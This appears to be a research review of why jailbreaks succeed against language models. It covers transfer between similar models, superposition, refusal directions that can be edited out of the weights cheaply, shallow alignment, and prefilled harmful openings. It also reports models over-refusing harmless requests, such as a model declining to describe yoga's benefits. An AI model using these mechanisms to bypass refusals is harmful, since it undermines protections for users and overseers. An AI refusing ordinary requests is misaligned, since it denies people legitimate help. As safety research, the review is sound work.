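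Jailbreaks may transfer more easily from one model to another than in the opposite direction, but similarity is the same both ways, so the researchers averaged transfer across the two directions. Twenty models make 190 pairs, though the paper gives the number as 380, which counts each pair in both directions.

Jailbreaks generally transferred better between more similar models, but Angell called the correlation loose. The clearest pattern was that no highly similar pair had poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Something besides similarity, at least as measured here, must therefore help jailbreaks transfer.

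The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues take this to suggest that the relationship strengthens with scale, which would fit the platonic representation hypothesis. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so the trend is based on few independent models.

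Models from the same family were usually more alike than models from different families, as one would expect if they shared training data. They may also have had similar safety training, so, as Angell acknowledged, similarity could be only a proxy for the real cause.

### Training one model on another's answers

To find out whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues set out to change it. They used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the replies of a "teacher". In each of their three pairs, the teacher and student came from different families. Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B. (The last number in each name gives the parameters in billions.)

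The training set contained the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and 5,120 refusals of plainly harmful requests, though in the talk Angell gave smaller figures, about 5,000 and 500. The student had written the refusals before this training began. They were needed because fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and Angell said that without them the training completely broke the student's safety training. The set included none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

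Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42. On average, the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors before distillation and about 59 after. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are substantial changes, given that Angell and colleagues rarely found a similarity above 0.5 in the original comparison. Most of the increase came early in training.

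When the researchers distilled a Llama 3 model into a smaller one from the same family, the similarity between them hardly changed. They suggest that such models may already be about as similar as the smaller one's capacity allows. Measuring transfer in such a case would be a useful check, because if transfer rose without a rise in similarity, something else in distillation would have to be the cause.

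In the three main pairs, transfer improved as similarity increased. To measure transfer, the researchers took the benchmark prompts that were strong against the student and averaged their success against the teacher. This average rose during distillation in every pair, with any cut-off for a strong prompt from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell described the gains as somewhat marginal, though larger for the largest pair.

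Distillation changes neither the teacher nor the prompts, so each prompt's success on the teacher is fixed. Among prompts that are strong against the student, average success on the teacher can rise only because the set of prompts has changed. Suppose four prompts are initially strong against the student and have success scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on the teacher, an average of 0.5. If distillation makes the student resist the last two, the average rises to 0.85, although no prompt has become more effective. Success on the student now better predicts success on the teacher because the student has acquired some of the teacher's resistance.

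In one such case from Angell's talk, a well-known role-play prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 on the original Qwen 2.5 7B but did poorly against Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless replies, Qwen resisted the prompt much better. Angell compared this to "subliminal learning", in which a model prompted to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to love owls too.

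The role-play case involves only one jailbreak, and Angell was wary of drawing conclusions from it. Qwen's training data also included 5,120 of its own refusals, which may have made it more resistant. Training Qwen on its own harmless replies plus the same refusals would show how much of the resistance came from Llama.

Angell and colleagues found stronger evidence by creating new jailbreaks. They optimized one set of prompts against each original student and another against its distilled version, then tried both sets on the teacher. The prompts made with the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair and around 50% or more for the larger ones. Since the two sets contain different prompts, the gain shows that distillation helped the researchers find attacks that worked better on the teacher.

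However, transfer did not rise closely in line with similarity. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. Another possibility is that distillation changes something else that affects transfer, such as how readily the student complies with instructions. The experiments also cover only three pairs, one training recipe and one way of optimizing attacks. Even so, the researchers consider the flaw deep enough to recommend defenses outside the model, such as separate classifiers.

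### Superposition as a possible flaw

These experiments don't identify the flaw. "We're not really sure what it is," Angell said in the talk, before raising one candidate, superposition.

A network uses superposition when it represents more properties, or features, than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the network's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third must partly overlap with at least one of them.

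Superposition is useful because it lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers but has more than 128,000 possible next tokens to predict. Superposition usually does little harm because most features are absent from any given input.

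The cost is interference between features that appear together. To read feature $j$, the network measures how far the activation $h$ lies along that feature's direction, $v_j$. If every direction has length 1, the reading is

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Here $a_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is really present, and the sum is the interference from all the others.

Three features could share two dimensions if their directions were evenly spaced, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions overlap by −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1. If all three are present at that strength, the first feature's reading is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as though it were absent. This works well as long as the three features seldom appear together.

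In a large network, each overlap may be tiny, but an attacker can combine many of them. For example, a request might activate a harmfulness feature at a strength of 1, while 100 unrelated features each overlap with that feature by −0.05. Extra text that activates each of the 100 features at a strength of 0.2 would change the harmfulness reading by 100 × 0.2 × (−0.05) = −1, reducing it to zero. Such text would probably look like gibberish, since ordinary writing is unlikely to combine those 100 features.

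### Evidence from toy models and image classifiers

Most research on this idea concerns adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a network. Elhage and colleagues linked these to superposition in toy models in 2022. Gorton and Lewis extended that work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such a network packs in more features when the features are rarer in the training data, so they could control superposition by changing how often features appeared.

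In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, more superposition made networks more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped at the stage where features pair up in opposite directions. The effect also ran the other way, as training networks to withstand attacks reduced superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues also used toy models to study transfer. Their networks receive evidence for several classes, compress it into fewer numbers than there are classes, and then pick the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can be found by simple addition, so the researchers could confirm that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. They predicted the best attack from the networks' directions, and a search program found attacks that closely matched the prediction. When a network had as many numbers as classes, it didn't need superposition, and all 1,000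 attempted attacks failed.

Whether an attack transferred between networks depended on how features occurred together in the training data. When the features appeared independently, networks with different random starting points arranged the features' directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of features tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When one overall pattern determined which features appeared, the networks arranged the directions almost identically, and 98% transferred.

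Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating the directions in one of these networks together doesn't change the best attack on it. Rotation doesn't change Angell and colleagues' similarity measure either, so the measure seems suited to detecting this kind of shared weakness.

These toy models show how the hypothesis of Angell and colleagues could be true. Even without safety training, the data shape the representations, which determine the weaknesses, so networks trained on similar data end up with similar weaknesses.

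The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on standard photograph datasets, with a layer near the end that compressed the class information into a few numbers. In one attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car, the altered pixels also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", in line with the overlaps between the class directions. The correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 when ten classes were compressed into two numbers, but only 0.16 with ten numbers.

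This much compression is artificial, and it cut the classifier's accuracy from 89% to 59%. But a similar effect appeared without compression when the researchers increased weight decay, a common training technique that keeps a network's parameters small. The correlation rose from 0.14 at the weakest setting to 0.79 at the strongest.

Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They couldn't adjust superposition directly in it, so they could test only whether training against attacks reduces superposition. They measured this indirectly by training other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to reconstruct the classifier's activations from a few features at a time, which should be easier if there is less superposition. The autoencoders did better on classifiers with more training against attacks. Gorton and Lewis also found that strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many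 features in the last stage of the classifier as unaltered images did, as one would expect if attacks add up many small overlaps.

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network can't become robust without giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides. Stevinson and colleagues make the more limited claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

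### From image classifiers to jailbreaks

None of this evidence comes from jailbreaks of language models. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, a jailbreak has to leave the model able to answer correctly, so interference would have to cancel the model's representation of harmfulness or refusal without disrupting the rest. Attacks on image classifiers also change the image only slightly, whereas many jailbreaks add several paragraphs of ordinary text.

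The superposition explanation fits jailbreaks that use machine-optimized strings best. Angell pointed to earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that these strings suppress a model's activation along the refusal direction, the direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. Interference between features could cause this suppression. It would also explain why the strings look strange, since training keeps interference low for combinations of features that are common in the data. The flaw would then be in the representation but would appear mainly on inputs unlike the training data.

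Angell was less sure that superposition explains role-play and persuasion jailbreaks, which transferred far more often than ciphers in the experiments. Angell suggested that these prompts set the model's helpfulness against its harmlessness and push it toward being helpful, which is essentially what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Angell suspected that jailbreaks have several causes, and that this is why no one has found a single cause.

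## The view that models recognize harm but do not act on it

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it if refusal depends on only a small part of that representation. On this view, a jailbreak can work without hiding the harm, by disrupting the part of the computation that turns the representation into a decision to refuse or answer. The idea grew out of experiments in which researchers found refusal surprisingly easy to switch off.

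### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each marker token after the instruction. Of the resulting directions, they kept the one that controlled refusal best.

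Normally, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little other damage. Most scores on general knowledge, science and math tests changed no more than expected by chance, though scores on a test of common misconceptions fell. The researchers could make the change permanent by editing a model's parameters, which cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

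The direction didn't fully control whether the model refused. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of one set of requests, but to only 23% when the prompt began with the model's standard safety instructions.

Arditi and colleagues warned that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that the direction itself might represent harm or danger. Their method, which compared the models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, could not settle this. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so any difference between the averages could reflect either harmfulness or refusal.

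### More than one direction

Later work found that refusal is less simple. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimization program to search for directions that control refusal, instead of averaging activations. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots+\lambda_nb_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

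where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to each other. All the models they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions, although control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one in an early layer may weaken another in a later layer. The researchers therefore looked for directions whose strength at every layer stayed the same when they removed the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the direction found by averaging. This suggests that several mechanisms contribute to refusal, though the program optimized all the directions towards the same example replies and may have missed others.

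Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Typical values were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded the refusal.

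Removing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated those refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. So a single direction can control most refusals of harmful requests in these models, even though the mechanism behind those refusals has more parts.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

To find out whether a direction in a model's activations represents harmfulness or refusal, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and none of the requests contained a jailbreak.

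They recorded the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. At each token, they checked whether the unusual cases lay closer to harmful requests the model had refused or to harmless ones it had answered.

| Request | Closer to, at the end of the instruction | Closer to, just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
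| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model refused just before the reply. Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. The harmfulness direction also varied more across types of harm than the refusal direction did.

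Some of this evidence is flawed. Zhao and colleagues tested which harmful requests a model would answer after removing the marker tokens that normally follow the instruction, because the model refused much less without them. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this step on 18 models and found that the models mostly became incoherent instead of complying. For Llama 3 8B, removing the markers raised the number of harmful requests counted as answered from 39 to 226, largely because the count included replies that gave no real answer.

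A second experiment doesn't depend on that step. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which the two directions should have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

For a request about making a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model replied "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

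The bomb result is more revealing because, if the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The direction seems instead to promote negative wording, whatever that wording means in context. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The research team accepted that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal.

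This also makes it harder to conclude from the cake result, as Zhao and colleagues did, that adding the refusal direction left the model's judgment of the request unchanged. A direction that promotes the word "No" could produce that reply even if the judgment had changed.

The harmfulness direction's own effect may not hold for every model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen 2.5 14B in a similar test. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B was 23% at first but fell to zero in a run that used changes of a fixed size and compared them with random directions.

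Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and found that this hardly changed how the models represented harmfulness. Some jailbreaks similarly weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, though in Llama 3.1 8B the two were clearly separate only in the later layers.

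### When refusal and moral content form

If refusal draws on little of what a model represents, one reason could be that refusal and those representations develop at different times. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3 7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published copies saved throughout its training.

Reblitz-Richardson computed three directions for moral content by comparing morally loaded text with neutral text from collections of stories, fables and everyday judgments. After only 1,000 steps of pretraining, these directions had a similarity of 0.869 to their final pretrained form, and this rose to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then turned them by about 40 degrees (a similarity of 0.757), and later stages of post-training left them almost unchanged.

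Reblitz-Richardson looked for a precursor of refusal by computing a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the pretrained model and comparing it with the refusal direction after post-training. The similarity was 0.155. Two random directions would average about 0.01, and a stricter comparison put the upper range of chance at 0.07. The pretrained model therefore contained a faint precursor, but most of the refusal mechanism was new.

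Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 overstates the difference between the moral directions and refusal, because the first number compares stages within pretraining and the second compares the model before and after post-training. The precursor of refusal also settled during pretraining, when its similarity to its final pretrained form rose from 0.93 to 1. The fairer comparison is across post-training, where the moral directions kept a similarity of 0.757 and refusal only 0.155, which is still a large gap. Some of the gap may arise because Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal at a marker token of the chat format, which plays a much larger role after post-training than before.

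### What refusal depends on

A mechanism that forms late could still use what the model learned earlier. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with patching, which involves copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes.

The experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one request might be for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson took the activity feeding into a marker token just before the reply and copied it from one request to the other. This changed the readings at that token along both the refusal direction and a direction for moral approval or disapproval.

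The next step was to copy only the part of the activity that lay along $k$ moral directions, and to calculate

$$R(k)=\frac{\text{change in the reading when only that part is copied}}{\text{change in the reading when everything is copied}}.$$

$R(k)$ rose steadily as $k$ increased for moral judgment, but not for refusal. It should have risen for both if they depended on the same broad moral content.

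| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying only the harmfulness direction produced 33% of the effect on refusal, at least as much as any of the sets of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the moral content that the model uses for judgment. However, two-thirds of the effect remains unexplained, so the experiment supports the claim about moral content better than the claim about a harm signal.

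The result is also uncertain. With 42 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for one measure of the gap between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment measured a change in an internal reading, not in actual refusals. OLMo-3 seldom refuses, and in one test it declined only about 17% of the most harmful requests.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Copying the harmfulness direction alone produced 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction stopped all refusals in the test but barely affected moral judgment.

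The evidence for two other models is weaker. Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between, with too few pairs to decide. In gpt-oss-20b, the refusal direction resembled the harmfulness direction, but Reblitz-Richardson did no patching to test whether refusal depended on it. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a request was harmless into gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning, the model answered 6 of 10 harmful requests that it had been refusing. Inserting an argument that a request was harmful made it refuse all 7 of the harmless requests tested.

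A narrow readout may therefore explain some models' failures better than others'. Angell's role-play example, which worked much better on Qwen than on Llama, fits this pattern, but it involves one prompt and two models that differ in many other ways. Chua and colleagues also jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B by several methods, so basing refusal on broad moral content does not by itself prevent jailbreaks.

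### Shallow alignment

Refusal can also be limited to the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, which they called shallow safety alignment.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities $p$ that a safety-trained model gives each possible next token $t$ with the probabilities $q$ from its pretrained version:

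$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or continue an answer. At the start of a reply, the pretrained model might give a refusal a probability of 10%, and the trained model 99%. The divergence is then about 2.2. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities might be 4% and 5%, for a divergence of about 0.001. When Qi and colleagues ran the pretrained and trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B over harmful answers, the divergence was likewise much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

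They also showed that those first tokens can make even a model without safety training much less harmful. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 69% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started its replies with one of several standard refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%. Pretraining data contains enough refusals for a model to continue one, so safety training can make a model look safe just by teaching it to start its replies with a refusal.

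Conversely, when Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as that opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues traced the problem to the training examples. People who write example refusals usually refuse from the start, rather than partway through a harmful answer. Preference optimization often scores the model's own replies, and once these reliably open with a refusal, the model rarely continues a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for doing so. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that the penalty for moving away from the earlier model favors small changes, and changing the first few tokens is an efficient way to alter the whole reply.

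A jailbreak could work even if the model represents the harm throughout, because safety training may have linked that representation to refusal only at the start of the reply. After that point, the activations can still represent harm without making a refusal more likely. Chua and colleagues found that models represent harmful content as harmful while writing it, even when they had not represented the prompt as harmful.

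Shallow alignment also strengthens Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. In the earlier calculation, safety training multiplied the odds of a refusal by 1,000 even after an opening phrase of agreement, which left one refusal for every 100 answers. If training multiplies the odds by only 2 after that phrase, the model refuses once for every 50,000 answers.

Qi and colleagues' main measurements come from two small models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but cites Qi and colleagues for this. It also presents a training method in which the model assesses a request before committing to a reply, which spreads the changes from safety training across that assessment. Shallow alignment therefore results from how developers train models and is not unavoidable.

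### Whether models use what a probe can detect

The main doubt about this view is whether what researchers have measured counts as "recognizing" harm, which a successful probe is not enough to settle.

Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first checked whether a harmfulness score at the end of the instruction was separate from the model's decision. For each pair of models, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered, and measured how well each model's score predicted its own refusals. They added the two AUROC values and subtracted 1. If both scores ranked the prompts in the same way, the two values would add up to 1, as with 0.7 and 0.3, because exactly one model refused each prompt. The result would then be 0.

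The result was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the models' probabilities of opening with a refusal. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two tokens carry different information, and it doesn't rely on their flawed step.

But the information at the end of the instruction may do little more than summarize the wording. Mishra and colleagues trained several classifiers on the same examples and tested them on reworded requests, including persuasive ones and harmless ones that sounded alarming. Zhao and colleagues' method had a median AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for a classifier that only weighs words and pairs of words. Better probes reached 0.81, but so did a classifier that used a separate model's general-purpose summary of the text.

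However, on persuasive requests, a probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind did better than a comparable text classifier in all 15 models, by a median of 0.11. The activations may therefore contain some information about disguised harm that is hard to get from the text alone. Mishra and colleagues also tested only fairly simple probes at two tokens, so they could have missed information spread across the prompt.

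Even if the activations represent harm, the model may not normally use that information to decide whether to refuse. Adding a harmfulness direction shows that a model can respond to it, but the added signal may be stronger than any an ordinary prompt produces. Patching is a better test because it copies activations from real requests. In OLMo-3, the harmfulness direction accounted for only a third of patching's effect on refusal.

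A model can also be right to ignore such a signal, because the signal can be wrong. One of Mishra and colleagues' harmless prompts asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. The harmfulness score for Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged the request at the end of the instruction, but the model answered it anyway.

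## When these are different explanations

The claim that safety training is too narrow is about how developers trained a model. The other two explanations are about where the trained model fails, either in how it represents a request or in how it uses that representation to decide whether to refuse. One jailbreak can fit the first explanation and either of the others, because narrow training can cause a poor representation or a poor rule for refusing. Whether the explanations conflict depends on what "out-of-distribution" means and which part of the model counts as its representation.

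### Three senses of out-of-distribution

Researchers don't agree on a definition of out-of-distribution text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) sorts cases by what has changed. In a background shift, the subject or style changes but the clues to the right label stay the same, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. In a semantic shift, the clues change, as when an assistant built to book flights receives a request for meal vouchers.

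A jailbreak can likewise be unusual as text or unusual as a request. The usual measure of unusual text is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p$ comes from a language model trained on the reference texts. If that model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if it gives every token 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. A request in Base64 would score very high against a set of ordinary requests. A fluent persona prompt might score no higher than any other piece of fiction. It could still be unusual as a request, if safety training contained no examples that ask for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

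Unusual text doesn't always cause errors. Arora, Huang and He trained a classifier to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. It was just as accurate on reviews of businesses (94.4%, against 93.8% on films), even though perplexity distinguished the two collections almost perfectly (AUROC 0.987). Another classifier, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.8% to 76.5% accuracy on a new collection that perplexity could distinguish from the old one only weakly (AUROC 0.68).

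The oddest-looking jailbreaks aren't the most successful either. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings and small alterations to the text were between 12.0% and 14.9%. Some of the encoded attacks may have failed because the model couldn't decode the request, or because the judge couldn't decode the reply. Still, if safety training leaves gaps, the ones most useful to attackers seem to involve unusual requests more than unusual text.

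A prompt can also be unusual in the model's activations. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measures this as a prompt's distance from the average activations of a reference set, adjusted for how much those activations normally vary. A prompt in ordinary words may be an outlier by this measure, while a strangely written one may not be if the early layers turn it into much the same activations as the plain request. The safety-training and representation views are hard to tell apart here because, under both, a successful jailbreak could have activations unlike those of the requests the model learned to refuse.

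### Making the claim testable

In any of these senses, testing whether a prompt is out-of-distribution requires the safety training data, which developers seldom publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used.

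Open weights don't solve the problem. Meta and Alibaba, which make Llama and Qwen, were among the less transparent companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. California and the European Union have passed disclosure laws, but these require only summaries of the training data (Orr, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026). A summary is unlikely to show whether any of the refusal examples were in Base64.

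A few models allow a proper test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of models released with all their training data, their code and thousands of intermediate versions. A researcher could choose one definition of out-of-distribution, collect new jailbreaks that the model can understand, and measure how far each one is from the safety training examples. The researcher would predict, before trying them, that the most distant will succeed most often, and could then retrain the model with examples close to the successful jailbreaks. The claim would be weakened if nearby attacks worked as often as distant ones, or if the retraining made no difference.

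*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did part of this with a public set of plain and disguised requests. A model trained on only the plain ones became very good at refusing plain harmful requests but only slightly better at resisting disguised ones. The researchers knew what the added training examples had left out, as Wang and colleagues did in their similar experiment. But knowing what the training examples cover may not be enough to predict which attacks will work. If the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) is accurate, something besides the training examples must matter.

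### Representation and readout

The other two explanations depend on dividing the model into two parts. Choose a layer and a token, and let $h$ be the activations there. Everything the model computes up to that point is a function $f$ that turns the prompt into $h$. The readout is a function $g$ that turns $h$ into a score, and the model refuses if the score is above a threshold $t$:

$$h=f(\text{prompt}),\qquad \text{refuse if } g(h)>t.$$

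*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreak detectors in the same way, and its results show how much the readout matters. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 27 of 100 disguised harmful requests. A readout trained to detect harmful requests usually ranked the successful attacks below the failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.22. A second readout, which used the same internal features but was trained on which attacks had worked, reached 0.93. The second readout may have detected the model's readiness to answer rather than harm, but the features contained information that the first had missed.

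The division also depends on the layer at which the model is split into representation and readout. Zhang and colleagues found that a jailbreak prompt can resemble a malicious request at some layers and an acceptable one at others. Mishra and colleagues measured how closely a harm score follows each model's own refusals at the token just before the reply. The result was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the layers and between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last 30%, so the decision seems to form in between. Almost any failure will look like a flaw in the representation if $h$ is taken from the last layer, where it already reflects the decision, and like a flaw in the readout if $h$ is taken after the first few layers, when the model has hardly begun to combine the words. A claim about either part therefore means little without a specified layer and token.

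### A worked example

Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Plain harmful requests are at (2, 0) and plain harmless ones are at (−2, 0). Safety training uses only these, and the model learns to refuse if $x$ is above 0. Attackers then use a disguise that puts harmful requests at (−1, 3) and harmless ones at (−1, −3).

| Request | Point | $x$ | $2x+y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
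| Plain harmless | (−2, 0) | −2 | −4 |
| Disguised harmful | (−1, 3) | −1 | 1 |
| Disguised harmless | (−1, −3) | −1 | −5 |

The learned rule misses the disguised harmful requests, but the rule "refuse if $2x+y$ is above 0" sorts all four kinds correctly. The representation is therefore good enough to separate them, and the model applies the wrong rule to it because nothing in its training favored a better one.

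More examples could fix this quickly. A common training method changes each weight by the error times its input. Since $y$ is 0 for every plain request, training on plain requests never changes the weight on $y$. Suppose the model starts with weights of 1 on $x$ and 0 on $y$ and receives one disguised harmful example. Its score is −1, which the logistic function converts to a 27% probability of refusing. The right answer is 100%, so the error is 0.73. With a step size of 1, the weights change by 0.73 × (−1, 3), and the score becomes $0.27x+2.19y$. This rule sorts all four kinds of request correctly, including disguised harmless requests, which the model has never trained on.

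On the view that models recognize harm but don't act on it, the failure is also in the readout, but the model already has a usable signal of harm. In the example, the model might calculate $2x+y$ when someone asks whether a request is dangerous, but use only $x$ to decide whether to refuse. Narrow training could cause this, in which case this view and the safety-training view describe the same failure.

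The explanations differ when refusal fails on a request that training covered. An opening phrase of agreement might raise the refusal threshold from 0 to 3. The model would then answer a plain harmful request at (2, 0), even though the request's representation is unchanged and training included many examples like it. Competing objectives and shallow alignment can both work this way.

Now suppose that disguised harmful and disguised harmless requests are both at (−1, 3). Any readout gives them the same score, so if the model refuses 80% of the harmful ones, it will also refuse 80% of the harmless ones. More examples can change that percentage but can't make it differ between the two groups.

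### When a model refuses both kinds

Real models sometimes behave much like this last case. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics and replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. They put each request in a template telling the model about the encoding.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
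|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

The table shows the share of requests each model refused. In a test with only harmful requests, Llama would look slightly safer than Qwen on encoded text, although it had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The lookalike letters were not the main reason, because Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests when the researchers put ordinary text in the same template, while Qwen refused 12%. With another encoding, mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so it still distinguished between them to some extent.

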